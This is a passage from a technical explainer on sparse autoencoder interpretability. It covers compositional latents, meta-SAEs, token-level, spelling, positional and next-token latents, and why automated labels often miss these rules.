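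If the missing-concept reading is right, a person or another language model should also be able to learn from enough examples to recognise new cases, including some from a group absent from the examples. A proposed concept that explains only the passages already seen has no more support than the patterns that annotators found along random directions in BERT. If nobody can learn to predict when the latent activates but the interventions show one consistent effect, the missing-concept reading remains possible, and one of the output-based labels that Paulo and colleagues propose may be more useful.

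## Latents that stand for a combination of concepts

A compositional latent represents a combination of concepts that separate latents could also represent. For example, an SAE might have a single latent for blue squares instead of one for blue and another for square. In the simplest case, a compositional latent fires only when concepts A and B are both present, whereas a polysemantic latent fires on either one.

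A label that names only one of the two concepts is too narrow for a disjunction and too broad for a conjunction. For a latent that fires only when A and B occur together, the label "A" covers every input that activates the latent but also every A without B, so the label has perfect recall and low precision.

A latent that stands for a combination of concepts can still be monosemantic. For example, "blue square" combines a colour and a shape, but it is a single concept that anyone can recognise in a new picture. A latent for "blue square" is not atomic, the term researchers use for a latent whose concept has no such parts.

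### Why sparsity favours combinations

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes, where every input is one shape in one colour. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and each input activates two of them. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and each input activates only one.

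To compare the penalties, suppose the six underlying features have perpendicular directions of length one, and each has strength 1 when present. The activation for a blue square is g_blue + g_square. Decoder directions must also have length one, so the combined latent has direction (g_blue + g_square)/√2 and must fire at √2 to reconstruct the activation.

| | Six separate latents | Nine combined latents |
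|---|---|---|
| Latents firing per input (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both SAEs reconstruct the input perfectly, but the combined latents halve L0 and lower the usual sparsity penalty by 29%. (The penalty also shrinks all activations slightly, which doesn't change the ranking at ordinary settings.)

Combined latents lower the penalty by the same amount for all nine pairings of colour and shape, however often each pairing occurs. The penalty therefore favours them even when colour and shape are statistically independent, as long as some colour and some shape are always present together. Unlike feature hedging, which requires correlated features and a shortage of latents, composition requires spare latents.

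The number of latents needed grows quickly if each combination has its own. Fifty topics and 100 common words would take 150 separate latents or 5,000 combined ones, so a real SAE has room for only some of the combinations. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) connects composition with factors that frequently occur together. Combined latents for these pairs do the most to reduce the number of latents active at once.

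Using one latent for both concepts also makes the reconstruction less accurate if their strengths vary separately. If blue has strength 1 and square 0.8, a single combined latent reconstructs both at 0.9, which gives a squared error of 0.02. But the sum of activations falls from 1.8 to 1.27, so the combined latent gives the lower loss only if the penalty coefficient α is above about 0.04.

Leask and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which SAEs trained on small toy models did learn composed features. Each input had one of two colours and one of two shapes (using the same names as before). The network compressed the inputs into two dimensions, with the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of the other. An SAE needs four latents whether it learns each colour and shape separately or learns the four pairings, so a difference in width can't explain which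 it learns. When the strengths of colour and shape varied independently, nearly all the SAEs learned the pairings, across a wide range of training settings.

The penalty again explains this, though the margin is small. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, separate latents have an average total activation of 1, while latents along the diagonals can rebuild the same inputs exactly with an average of 0.94. However, the "blue circle" latent, whose direction is blue plus circle, then fires on blue squares whose blue is stronger than their square. The "blue square" latent also fires on these inputs and adds too much square. Circle is the opposite of square in this network, so the "blue circle" latent removes the excess.

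It is debatable whether the SAEs made a mistake here. In another version of the experiment, the two strengths always matched, so every activation lay on a diagonal. Someone who saw only the activations would have no reason to prefer the original colours and shapes, so the pairings are arguably the right answer. In a fairer test, 75% of inputs contained only a colour or only a shape. SAEs then found the separate features more often, but not reliably at any setting. By the same arithmetic, the penalty should clearly favour separate latents in that case, since their average total activation is 0.63, compared with 0.77 for the pairings. The remaining failures therefore look more like training that got stuck than an effect of the penalty.

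Matryoshka SAEs limit composition by requiring a small inner dictionary to reconstruct the input by itself. An inner dictionary with six latents, for example, can't give each of nine combinations of concepts its own latent. Martin-Linares and Ling report that Matryoshka SAEs show substantially less composition than other designs on benchmarks, but that latents within a level can still be composed.

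### Meta-SAEs and the "Einstein" latent

In a language model nobody knows the colours and shapes in advance. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, looked for them by training a second SAE on the first one. Where an ordinary SAE rebuilds the model's activations, a meta-SAE rebuilds the decoder directions of another SAE. It approximates each direction dᵢ as a sum of a few meta-latents:

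dᵢ ≈ b′ + Σₖ mₖ(dᵢ) uₖ

Here uₖ is the direction of meta-latent k, mₖ(dᵢ) is how strongly it activates on dᵢ, and b′ is a common offset. The training data consists only of the decoder directions, one for each latent, with no text.

Their best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilt its direction from six meta-latents, for science and scientists (with a weight of 0.31), prominent figures (0.30), astronomical terms (0.25), German names and words (0.21), electricity and energy (0.20), and words that start with a capital E (0.19). Most of these are plausibly things a model would need to represent at the word "Einstein". Electricity is less obvious, since Einstein is known for relativity. Bussmann and colleagues point out that relativity and quantum mechanics are rarer concepts, and a small dictionary probably uses the nearest common one instead.

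Leask and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, evaluated the method more fully. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents, which had been trained on the eighth layer of GPT-2 small. About four meta-latents fired on each direction. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the latents share a great deal of structure, but almost half of the variance remains unexplained. The unexplained part may well include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

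To test whether the decompositions made sense, GPT-4o-mini labeled the latents and then the meta-latents. The same model then read the labels of the meta-latents active on one latent and picked that latent's label from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that the meta-latents are related to the latent they decompose, but weaker evidence that they are the right parts, because the four wrong options came from random latents. Labels about science and Germany would be enough to tell a latent for Einstein from one for semicolons, but might not be enough to tell it from one for Max Planck.

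Some of the other decompositions contain associations as well as parts. A latent for rugby has meta-latents for sports activities, words that start with R, and references to Ireland, which is associated with rugby but isn't part of the concept. A latent for the Android operating system has meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

### Sums of directions and sets of conditions

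Calling a latent compositional can mean either that its decoder direction is approximately a sum of other directions or that it fires only when several conditions hold. A meta-SAE tests only the first claim, because it uses neither the encoder nor any text.

The Einstein latent's direction includes science, fame and Germanness, but its only firing condition is that the text refers to Einstein. It should stay off in a passage about Max Planck, even though he was also a famous German scientist. The label "famous German scientists" would therefore have good recall but very poor precision. The latent adds all three directions because Einstein always has these properties, so one latent can supply them together.

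A latent can also be a conjunction without having a composite direction. The model may represent a particular pair of concepts with a separate direction, unrelated to the directions for the two concepts. A latent for that direction would fire only when both are present, and a meta-SAE would not be able to decompose it. Conversely, the "blue circle" latent in the toy model isn't a clean conjunction, because it fires on some blue squares even though its direction is exactly the sum of the "blue" and "circle" directions.

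In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) treats a decoder direction that is easy to rebuild from others as a sign that the latent fires on unrelated contexts. These are separate properties, and the paper's example, the Einstein latent, has only the first, since it fires on one thing. Levinson does grant that Einstein may be a good use of a latent. To discourage such directions, Levinson proposes training an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalising the SAE for every direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds well.

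On GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents, this lowered the average association between the firing of different latents by 7.5% but raised the squared reconstruction error by 9.3%. The average label score on a version of fuzzing, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.230 to 0.248. This gain is small and uneven, since only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary SAE.

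One of Levinson's case studies suggests that less decomposable latents are not always easier to label. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", which scored 0.727. The new SAE had separate latents for "too" meaning "excessively", which scored 0.681, and "too" meaning "also", which scored only 0.174. Separating the senses may be useful for steering a model, but "the word 'too'" was already a good short label. At the strongest penalty, the association between latents rose instead of falling. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even where their shared geometry reflects real structure in the data.

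A composite latent doesn't necessarily have the same effect on the model's output as its parts added together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) explains that a linear decoder doesn't guarantee additive effects, because later layers can make the effects of latents reinforce, suppress or depend on one another. For example, if either of two latents is enough to make the model answer in German, removing only one changes nothing, but removing both changes the answer. The paper proposes measuring such interactions by removing different subsets of latents from a prompt, with everything else fixed, and comparing the effects.

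### Composites with and without a name

The number of parts in a latent does not reliably predict the length of its label. "Einstein" is one word, though the direction it labels has at least six parts. A latent that fires on plural nouns in algebra texts combines only two conditions, but its label has to state both because English has no word for such nouns.

The length of a label depends partly on the vocabulary of whoever writes it. English speakers can label a latent for adult female horses "mare", but speakers of a language without such a word would need a phrase. Specialist knowledge also matters. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64, a code that writes data as strings of letters and digits. One fired mainly on letters and one on digits. The third fires on base64 that decodes to ordinary text, but they could see no rule for it until they noticed that it responded to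 a token that stands for six spaces. "Base64-encoded text" is a short label for a programmer, but someone who had never heard of base64 would see three latents that fire on gibberish, one of them without a clear pattern.

An explainer model has a larger vocabulary than any one person, which helps it find a name for a combination of concepts if one exists. It still has to use a longer description if there is no name or if readers wouldn't know it. Coining a word for plural nouns in algebra texts would shorten the label for that combination to one word without changing the SAE.

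A short phrase can state two conditions. For example, "plural nouns in algebra texts" is no longer than many labels in use. A short label is harder to write when a latent combines more conditions, and the label is too broad if the explainer leaves one out. Semantic regexes, a structured format for labels, are one way to write each condition separately.

### Common words in particular contexts

Combinations of a word and a subject are especially common. Bricken and colleagues call them token-in-context features. One of their latents fires mainly on "the" in mathematical prose. In one of their larger dictionaries, more than a hundred latents fire mainly on "the", each in a different context.

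A label for a latent that requires two conditions can easily omit one of them. In an invented example, a corpus contains 50,000 instances of "the" and 20,000 tokens of mathematical prose, with an overlap of 1,200 tokens, and a latent fires on exactly those 1,200. The labels "the word 'the'" and "mathematical prose" both have a recall of 1, but their precision is only 0.024 and 0.06, respectively. The label "the word 'the' in mathematical prose" has a recall and precision of 1.

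An explainer that reads only activating passages cannot distinguish between the labels "the word 'the'", "mathematical prose" and "'the' in mathematical prose", because every marked token is "the" and every passage is mathematical. It could distinguish them if it also read passages where the latent stays off, including some with "the" in a cookbook and some with other words in a proof. Random passages often contain "the" outside mathematics but rarely contain proofs, so they rule out "the word 'the'" much more readily than "mathematical prose".

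Even the label with both conditions is not quite right for the real latent. The latent fires most strongly on "the", but also on words such as "this" and "special" in mathematical text. The same kind of word follows all of these, and the latent raises the probability of nouns such as "denominator" and "theorem". A label based on its output, "predicts mathematical noun phrases", covers the exceptions without listing them, so part of the difficulty came from describing the latent by its input.

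Bricken and colleagues did not expect so many latents of this kind, and they ask whether the model itself combines concepts this way. The model could use a compositional code, with one direction for "the" and another for physics, and the SAE might have merged them because that is sparser. In that case, a better training method might recover the two separate features. Or the model could use a local code, with a separate direction for "the" in physics, which would make the SAE right and the long label accurate.

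"Towards Monosemanticity" suggests that the model at least partly uses a local code, with a separate direction for each combination of concepts, because this allows sharper predictions. In the paper's one-layer model, each latent adds to the score of every possible next word. If "the" and physics have separate directions, the physics direction has to raise the score of "spacetime" by the same amount after "the" as after "a" or "of", whereas a single direction for "the" in physics can raise it only after "the". This is useful to the model whenever the subject's effect on the next word depends on the preceding word.

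This would make a local code useful, but doesn't show that the model uses one. Bricken and colleagues also found that more specific latents make more specific predictions. The latent for "the" in machine learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and the one for "the" in abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". But a merged latent would do the same, since the sum of a direction for "the" and one for machine learning would also promote "dataset". A better test would check whether the effect of the pairing differs from the sum of the separate effects.

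### Using one SAE to take another apart

A meta-SAE is itself an SAE and has the same biases as the first one. Because it also reconstructs its data from a few active units, it may learn one unit for a combination of concepts instead of a separate unit for each. Some meta-latents look composite. For example, the direction for a latent about Paris includes a meta-latent for French cities and regions, which could be divided further into "French" and "city". The result also depends on the meta-SAE's width. If it has as many meta-latents as there are latents, it could assign one to each, and every latent would then appear atomic.

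A meta-SAE is trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Each direction counts once, however often its latent fires, so a rare concept has as much weight as a common one, and a concept that the first SAE split among many latents has more. The meta-SAE might therefore find parts that reflect how the first SAE allocated its latents rather than how the model computes.

In partial reply, Leask and colleagues compared the meta-latents with the latents of smaller SAEs trained directly on the model's activations, and found close matches, especially in an SAE with 3,072 latents. When they replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from ordinary SAEs and retrained its encoder, its reconstruction became only slightly worse. Their other method, SAE stitching, which moves latents between SAEs of different sizes, also showed that some latents in a larger SAE resemble several in a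 smaller one. These results make it unlikely that the parts are an artefact of training on decoder directions. They don't remove the doubt about SAEs in general, because the smaller SAEs are subject to the same sparsity pressure.

Meta-latents and the latents of a smaller SAE can have similar directions but still group the larger SAE's latents differently. Bussmann and colleagues linked latents that shared a meta-latent, and separately linked latents that were close to the same latent in the smaller SAE. Only about 29% of the links were the same in both sets.

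Evidence from the model's behaviour depends less on these choices. Bussmann and colleagues tried to change what GPT-2 small predicts about Tokyo. When they replaced the Tokyo latent with the Paris latent, the model's predictions shifted towards France, French, Europe and the euro. When they instead removed three of the Tokyo latent's meta-latents and added a Paris meta-latent for features of Romance languages, the predictions shifted towards French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia. At least some parts of the direction can therefore be changed separately, which would be hard to explain if the decomposition were arbitrary.

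The experiment covered only a few major cities, and the researchers found the successful edits by trying every combination of meta-latents, without checking how else the edits affected the model. One edit moved Tokyo to France using a meta-latent for words containing "us", which they could not satisfactorily explain. Bussmann and colleagues don't claim to have found the true atoms of the model's computation, and say they would not be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width. Their evidence that many latents have parts is much stronger than their evidence for any particular list of those parts.

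## Latents that follow a token or a position

A latent with many parts can have a one-word name, as "Einstein" shows. Yet some latents that follow a rule simple enough to program in one line get a vague label about meaning from the explainer. Four such rules recur in the research. A latent may fire on one exact token, on tokens that share a spelling pattern, at certain positions in the text regardless of the words there, or wherever the model is about to favour a certain kind of next token. Most of these latents have a short, accurate description, but the explainer misses it because it looks for a topic or because the passages it sees leave out the evidence.

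### One exact token

A latent that follows a single token, such as "space", fires on it in every sense but stays off on synonyms such as "gap".

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched published SAEs for latents that one word dominates. A latent had to meet three conditions on its 20 highest activations. The second-highest activation had to be at least 30% below the highest. One word, in any capitalisation, had to account for at least 60% of the 20 activations. The top token had to begin with a space, which marks the start of a word.

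In twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small, one per layer, 364 latents met all three conditions, and 91% of them were in the first layer. Without the third condition, the count was 4,227. Most of the latents that follow a token in this model therefore follow fragments, punctuation marks or other tokens that are not whole words with a space before them.

The best label for each of the 364 latents is usually the word it fires on. But only 64% of their labels on Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE latents, contained that word, compared with 8% for other latents. Some of the remaining labels may still be right. For example, "the definite article" is a good label for a latent that fires on "the". But the remaining labels are probably not all of this kind.

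The clearest examples of invented meaning come from untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and had another model label the latents. The table gives four of the results.

| Token | Where the latent fired | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Stark" | Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions, Tony Stark | "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something" |
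| "Christian" | Hans Christian Andersen, Christian leaders | Proper nouns, objects or places, "often related to religion or technology" |
| "tasks" | Tasks that earn cryptocurrency, the tasks of mitochondria | "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished" |
| "lat" | A latimes.com address, "superlativeness", "Dovlatov" | Common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives "found in various contexts" |

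For "Stark" and "Christian", every weight in the network was random, so it had no concept of authority or religion for the latent to represent. The explainer found a theme in the surrounding words or the token's usual meaning. The label for "tasks" is the least wrong of the four, but it also covers "duties" and "chores", which would not activate a latent for the token "tasks".

Trained models produce the same mistake. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent in Llama 3.1 8b that fires on "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 had labelled it "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s.'" The label correctly describes the word "Hates", but it also covers thousands of other verbs. A language model then wrote a sentence to fit the label, about an analyst who "checks", "signs" and "sends", and the latent did not fire on it.

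Their own label, "titles of films that include the word 'Hates'" and variations, did much better. A sentence listing three invented titles, such as "She Hates Paris", activated the latent at 12.44, about four times the maximum that Neuronpedia had recorded. But every title in that sentence contained "Hates", so the test did not show whether the activation depends on the film context or would be just as strong for "Hates" in a newspaper headline. Finding out would require testing the capitalised word outside film titles, and film titles without the word.

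SAEExplainer's training may encourage this kind of surplus detail. SAEExplainer is a language model that receives a latent's decoder direction and proposes several labels. Another model writes texts to fit each label, and the label's score is the highest activation that any of these texts produces. Training favours labels with high scores. This penalises a label such as "third-person verbs", whose texts rarely contain "Hates", but not a label with an unnecessary condition, as long as its texts still contain the word.

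### Label scores on networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues did not set out to collect bad labels. They wanted to know whether the usual measures of SAE quality could tell a trained model from one that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia family of models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
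- the same, but with the original token embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control that used the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

The SAEs had 64 latents for every dimension of the model's activations, with 32 active on each token. Llama 3.1 70b labelled 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. Heap and colleagues scored the labels mainly by fuzzing and summarised the scores as AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. A judge that guessed at random would have an AUROC of 0.5.

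On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The other models showed broadly the same pattern, although the trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest ones. That advantage fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Training SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results for two of the models, and so did changing the width and sparsity for another.

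In a random network with fixed embeddings, the token "tasks" is represented by the same list of numbers every time it enters the network. The random layers change these numbers but leave enough of the pattern for an SAE to find. In the control, "tasks" has no fixed pattern and the label scores drop sharply, which suggests that the scores depend on that pattern.

A short calculation shows why random weights need not destroy the pattern. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few underlying features, x = Dz, where z holds the strengths of the features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

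Wx = (WD)z

The features have new directions, but the same few are present at the same strengths, so the result is still a sparse sum. This calculation leaves out the non-linear steps in real networks. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that these steps can preserve sparse structure and may add to it, but they did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

They propose a rough measure of how abstract a latent is, based on the number of different tokens that activate it. Take the passages with the strongest activations and let pₜ be the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. The entropy of these shares is

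H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits. One that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that fires equally on 64 has an entropy of 6 bits.

Entropy rose from early to late layers in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. It was generally lower in the random models and did not rise with depth. Latents in the random models that fired on a wider range of tokens had worse labels. This trend was weaker in the trained model, where some latents fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. These latents are the best candidates for concepts that the model has learned.

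Entropy alone is a poor guide to how abstract a latent is, as Heap and colleagues partly acknowledge by calling it an indirect measure. A latent that fires on every token ending in "u" or at the fortieth position of every text has high entropy but isn't abstract. The control had the highest entropy because its latents followed no consistent pattern. Conversely, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose has an entropy near 0 even though it depends on the subject of the text. High entropy is evidence of abstractness only when the latent also has an accurate label that describes a meaning.

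A high score for a token-level latent can be genuine without being evidence that the network learned anything, since "the word 'tasks'" would be an accurate label for a latent in a random network. A high average score for a whole SAE may come largely from latents that recover which token went into the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites the study by Heap and colleagues under an earlier title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The later title fits the evidence better because it places the problem in the metrics. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one.

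Token-level latents may still matter in trained models. Cho and colleagues removed such latents from five models, using several families of SAE, and measured the effect on the model's score for the corresponding token. The score fell significantly in 178 of 208 combinations of SAE and layer. However, they chose latents whose decoder directions were close to the token's embedding. GPT-2 and Gemma use the same embeddings to score possible next tokens, so removing such a direction tends to lower the token's score even if no later layer uses it. The result is good evidence that the latents affect the output, but weaker evidence that the model computes with them.

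### Spelling patterns

A spelling-level latent fires on many tokens that share letters but not meaning. In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the labels of the first 50 latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 2b. The labels came from Delphi, the software EleutherAI built for Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer. Latent 36 fires on tokens that end in "u", but its label was "short substrings".

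That label is easy to arrive at because many tokens ending in "u" are fragments of words, so most of the marked examples are short substrings. Its recall may even be fairly high, but its precision must be very low, since nearly every text is full of short substrings that end in other letters. Two examples would be enough to separate the descriptions. If the latent fires on the whole word "menu" but not on the fragment "th", the final letter is a better explanation than length.

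Parkhamchuk and Payne point out that current language models struggle to recognise letter patterns from a handful of examples. An explainer model also receives its text as tokens, so it may process "menu" as a single unit, without direct access to the last letter, though it has a great deal of information about the word's meaning. A program can compare the first and last letters of the activating tokens directly, and running it before the explainer begins takes very little compute.

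Even when a latent seems to follow a spelling pattern, a grammatical category may fit the same examples. *Beyond Redundancy* describes the latents that fire on "apples" in the sentence "I love apples but hate oranges completely." One follows plural nouns, another countable nouns, and a third tokens ending in "s". The researchers assigned these meanings by reading the five tokens that activated each latent most strongly. If those five were "apples", "cars", "books", "trees" and "dogs", all three descriptions would fit. Testing the latent on words that fit only some of the descriptions would show which is right. Such words include "children", a plural that doesn't end in "s", the singular noun "bus", and the verb "runs".

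### Position in the text

A positional latent fires depending on where a token is, for instance near the start of the input or at the end of a long sentence. An ordinary labelling pipeline cannot reveal that a latent follows position in the whole input. For example, a pipeline like that of Paulo and colleagues could not show that a latent fires at positions 40 to 44 of every text.

1. The pipeline runs the model on stretches of 256 tokens and records that the latent fires five times in each, always at positions 40 to 44.
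2. It cuts out 32 tokens around these activations and discards the position numbers. The token that was number 42 might now be number 16 in a short passage.
3. The explainer reads 40 of these passages. The marked words are "of the river near Lyon" in one and "she would not have gone" in another. Nothing in the text connects them.
4. The explainer has to return a phrase, so it names something that is common in any text, such as "function words and nouns in narrative passages".
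5. The judge receives passages cut in the same way. Even if it had the correct label, it could not tell a passage from positions 30 to 61 from one that began at position 130. The correct label would therefore score about 0.5 on detection.

A better explainer would not solve the problem, because the last step would give the right rule no credit. The vague label could even score slightly higher if the marked words happened to include a few more function words than the comparison passages.

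Positions close to a visible boundary are easier to identify. A passage cut from the very start of a text has no earlier words, which the explainer may detect. If a latent fires on the second word of each sentence, the passage usually includthe preceding full stop, but the explainer still has to count words instead of looking for a topic. Paragraphs are often longer than 32 tokens, so the passage usually omits the beginning of the paragraph.

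To find positional units, researchers have generally compared activations with position numbers directly. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, did this for neurons in the OPT family of models before SAEs were common. For each neuron they calculated the mutual information between its firing and the position, which measures how much knowing one helps to predict the other. Let f be how often the neuron fires overall, and f_p how often it fires at position p. The mutual information is the average, over all positions, of

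f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f))

A neuron that fires equally often at every position scores 0, and one that always fires in the first half of the text and never in the second scores log 2, or about 0.69. Voita and colleagues tested neurons on 2,048-token texts from encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code, and counted a neuron as positional if it scored above 0.05. Some neurons fired only within certain ranges of positions, regardless of the kind of text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of these neurons together covered every position. The patterns were less clear in larger models.

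This threshold can miss neurons that respond only to the start of a text. A neuron that always fires at the first ten positions and nowhere else scores only about 0.03, even though position predicts its firing perfectly. Because the neuron is off almost everywhere, there is little uncertainty for position to remove. SAE latents are usually off almost everywhere too, so a search for positional latents needs a different measure.

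In *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) studied an SAE trained on the input to the first layer of GPT-2 small. Each activation there is exactly the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so they could calculate every possible input to the SAE. For each latent, they averaged the activation over all tokens at each position and used the highest average as the latent's position score, a measure suited to sparse latents.

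About 50 of the 24,576 latents had a high score. The first few positions had their own latents, and later positions shared a latent with their neighbours. Neighbouring positions have very similar embeddings, so separate latents would add little. Chughtai and Lau also found that positional and token-level latents were almost entirely separate, as expected from a simple sum of the two embeddings. They did not expect this to hold in later layers, which mix information from different tokens.

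Position can also affect when an unrelated latent fires. The SAE was trained only on texts of up to 128 tokens. Beyond that length, a latent that should fire on arrows such as "->" also fired on the fragment "leep". A label like "arrows" could therefore pass every test on short passages and fail on longer texts. The problem is probably less serious in recent models, most of which handle position differently from GPT-2.

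In later layers, position often means the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined the latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 2b that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They measured how strongly the model's activation pointed along each latent's decoder direction in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, and calculated the rank correlation between this and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the beginning of the text. They counted a latent as positional if any of the three correlations was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

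Latents that followed position in a sentence or paragraph were common before the tenth layer, and latents that followed position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. The researchers used line breaks to find the paragraph latents, but these latents still followed position in the paragraph when extra line breaks were added as formatting. "Distance from the start of the paragraph" is therefore a better label for them than "distance from the last line break".

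A correlation of 0.4 is only moderate, so a latent could meet this test but still depend heavily on other things. The test also applies to the decoder direction, not the encoder, so a label such as "late in the sentence" may describe the direction well but be a poor predictor of exactly where the latent fires.

Such frequent latents seem to reflect something in the model, although there was reason to suspect that they were a by-product of training the SAE. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the directions of the frequent latents from the model's activations and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned hardly any frequent latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer latents, the new SAE learned frequent latents again. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the frequent latents.

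### The next token

Some latents are easier to interpret by looking at the tokens that follow. In one of the last layers of Gemma 2 2b, Sun and colleagues found 114 latents that each raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens starting with a particular letter. One of them fires on 16% of all tokens. Of the 100 tokens whose scores it changes most, 98 begin with "R".

A latent that affects next tokens beginning with "R" can fire on almost any word, because almost any word can come before one that begins with "R". If an explainer is given only the places where the latent fires, its examples will include "the", "of" and many other words, and it will probably label them function words or general prose. "Affects next tokens that begin with R" is just as short and far more accurate, but supporting that label requires looking at the latent's effect on the output.

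Parkhamchuk and Payne judged that 7 of their 50 latents were mainly about the output and that the pipeline had missed this. They say latent 11 anticipates a next token related to applications. Their description scored 55% on detection, while the pipeline's description of the input scored 85.5%. Detection tests only where a latent fires, so the higher score does not prove that the pipeline's description explains the latent better. A judge given a description of the latent's effect would have to work out where a model might predict a word about applications, including places where a different word follows.

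In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give the explainer two kinds of evidence about the output, VocabProj and TokenChange. For VocabProj, they multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the explainer reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. For TokenChange, they run the model on 32 random prompts, set the latent to a high value, and list the tokens whose scores change most. VocabProj needs only one multiplication, while TokenChange takes more computation but includes the effects of any layers between the latent and the output.

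The researchers tested the resulting labels in two ways. The first tested whether a label described the inputs that activate the latent. A language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five activated the latent more on average. The second tested whether the label described the latent's effect on output. The researchers strengthened the latent while the model under study wrote several short texts, then did the same with two other randomly chosen latents. A judge picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

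On SAEs for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2b, labels based on activating passages passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj labels. The passage-based labels did better on the input test. Showing the explainer both the passages and the VocabProj tokens raised the input pass rate further, from about 57% to 67%, so evidence about the output also helped the explainer describe the input. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that part of this gain may come from longer labels, because a label that mentions more things gives the sentence writer more chances to include a word that activates the latent.

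In a comparison of input and output labels for 100 latents, all of which had passed the relevant tests, the two labels were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, the output label gave a broader version of the same idea, and for another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. One latent fires on passages about business and competition and promotes words related to war. Neither description is enough alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". These proportions probably overstate how often the labels agree or fit together, because the sample excluded latents with a poor label of either kind.

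The highest-scoring tokens need careful interpretation, especially in early layers. Voita and colleagues found neurons that fire on one word and promote words likely to follow it, such as a neuron for "weather" that promotes "patterns" and "conditions". More than 80% of these neurons also lower the score of the word that activates them. In contrast, Cho and colleagues found that for 89% of the latents they had identified by their activations, the top promoted token was the same word that activated the latent.

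These results are compatible because a neuron adds something new to the residual stream, whereas a latent trained on the stream may describe what is already there, including the word the model has just read. A first-layer latent whose top promoted token is "weather" most likely represents that the current word is "weather", not that the model expects the word again. Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise found that VocabProj labels described the output less well in early layers than in later ones.

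Researchers can also use lists of promoted tokens to write prompts that activate latents that appear never to fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such latents in Gemma 2 2b and tried prompts based on the latents' VocabProj and TokenChange results. They activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in the MLP layers. In 73% of the successful cases, a start-of-text marker and a single token were enough. Many of these latents may follow rare tokens. But such a short prompt also puts the token at the beginning of the input, so some may be responding to its position.

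Neither method helps much with a purely positional latent, because no set of words means "the fortieth token". Some latents also affect the output in a way no list of tokens can express. Sun and colleagues found a pair in Gemma 2 2b whose activity closely follows how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing the pair made the model's predictions more concentrated. Latents of this type mostly promote odd strings that rarely appeared in training, and the passages that activate them have no obvious pattern. The researchers identified the pair's role only by measuring the spread of the model's predictions with and without it.

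## When a specific latent takes over cases from a general one

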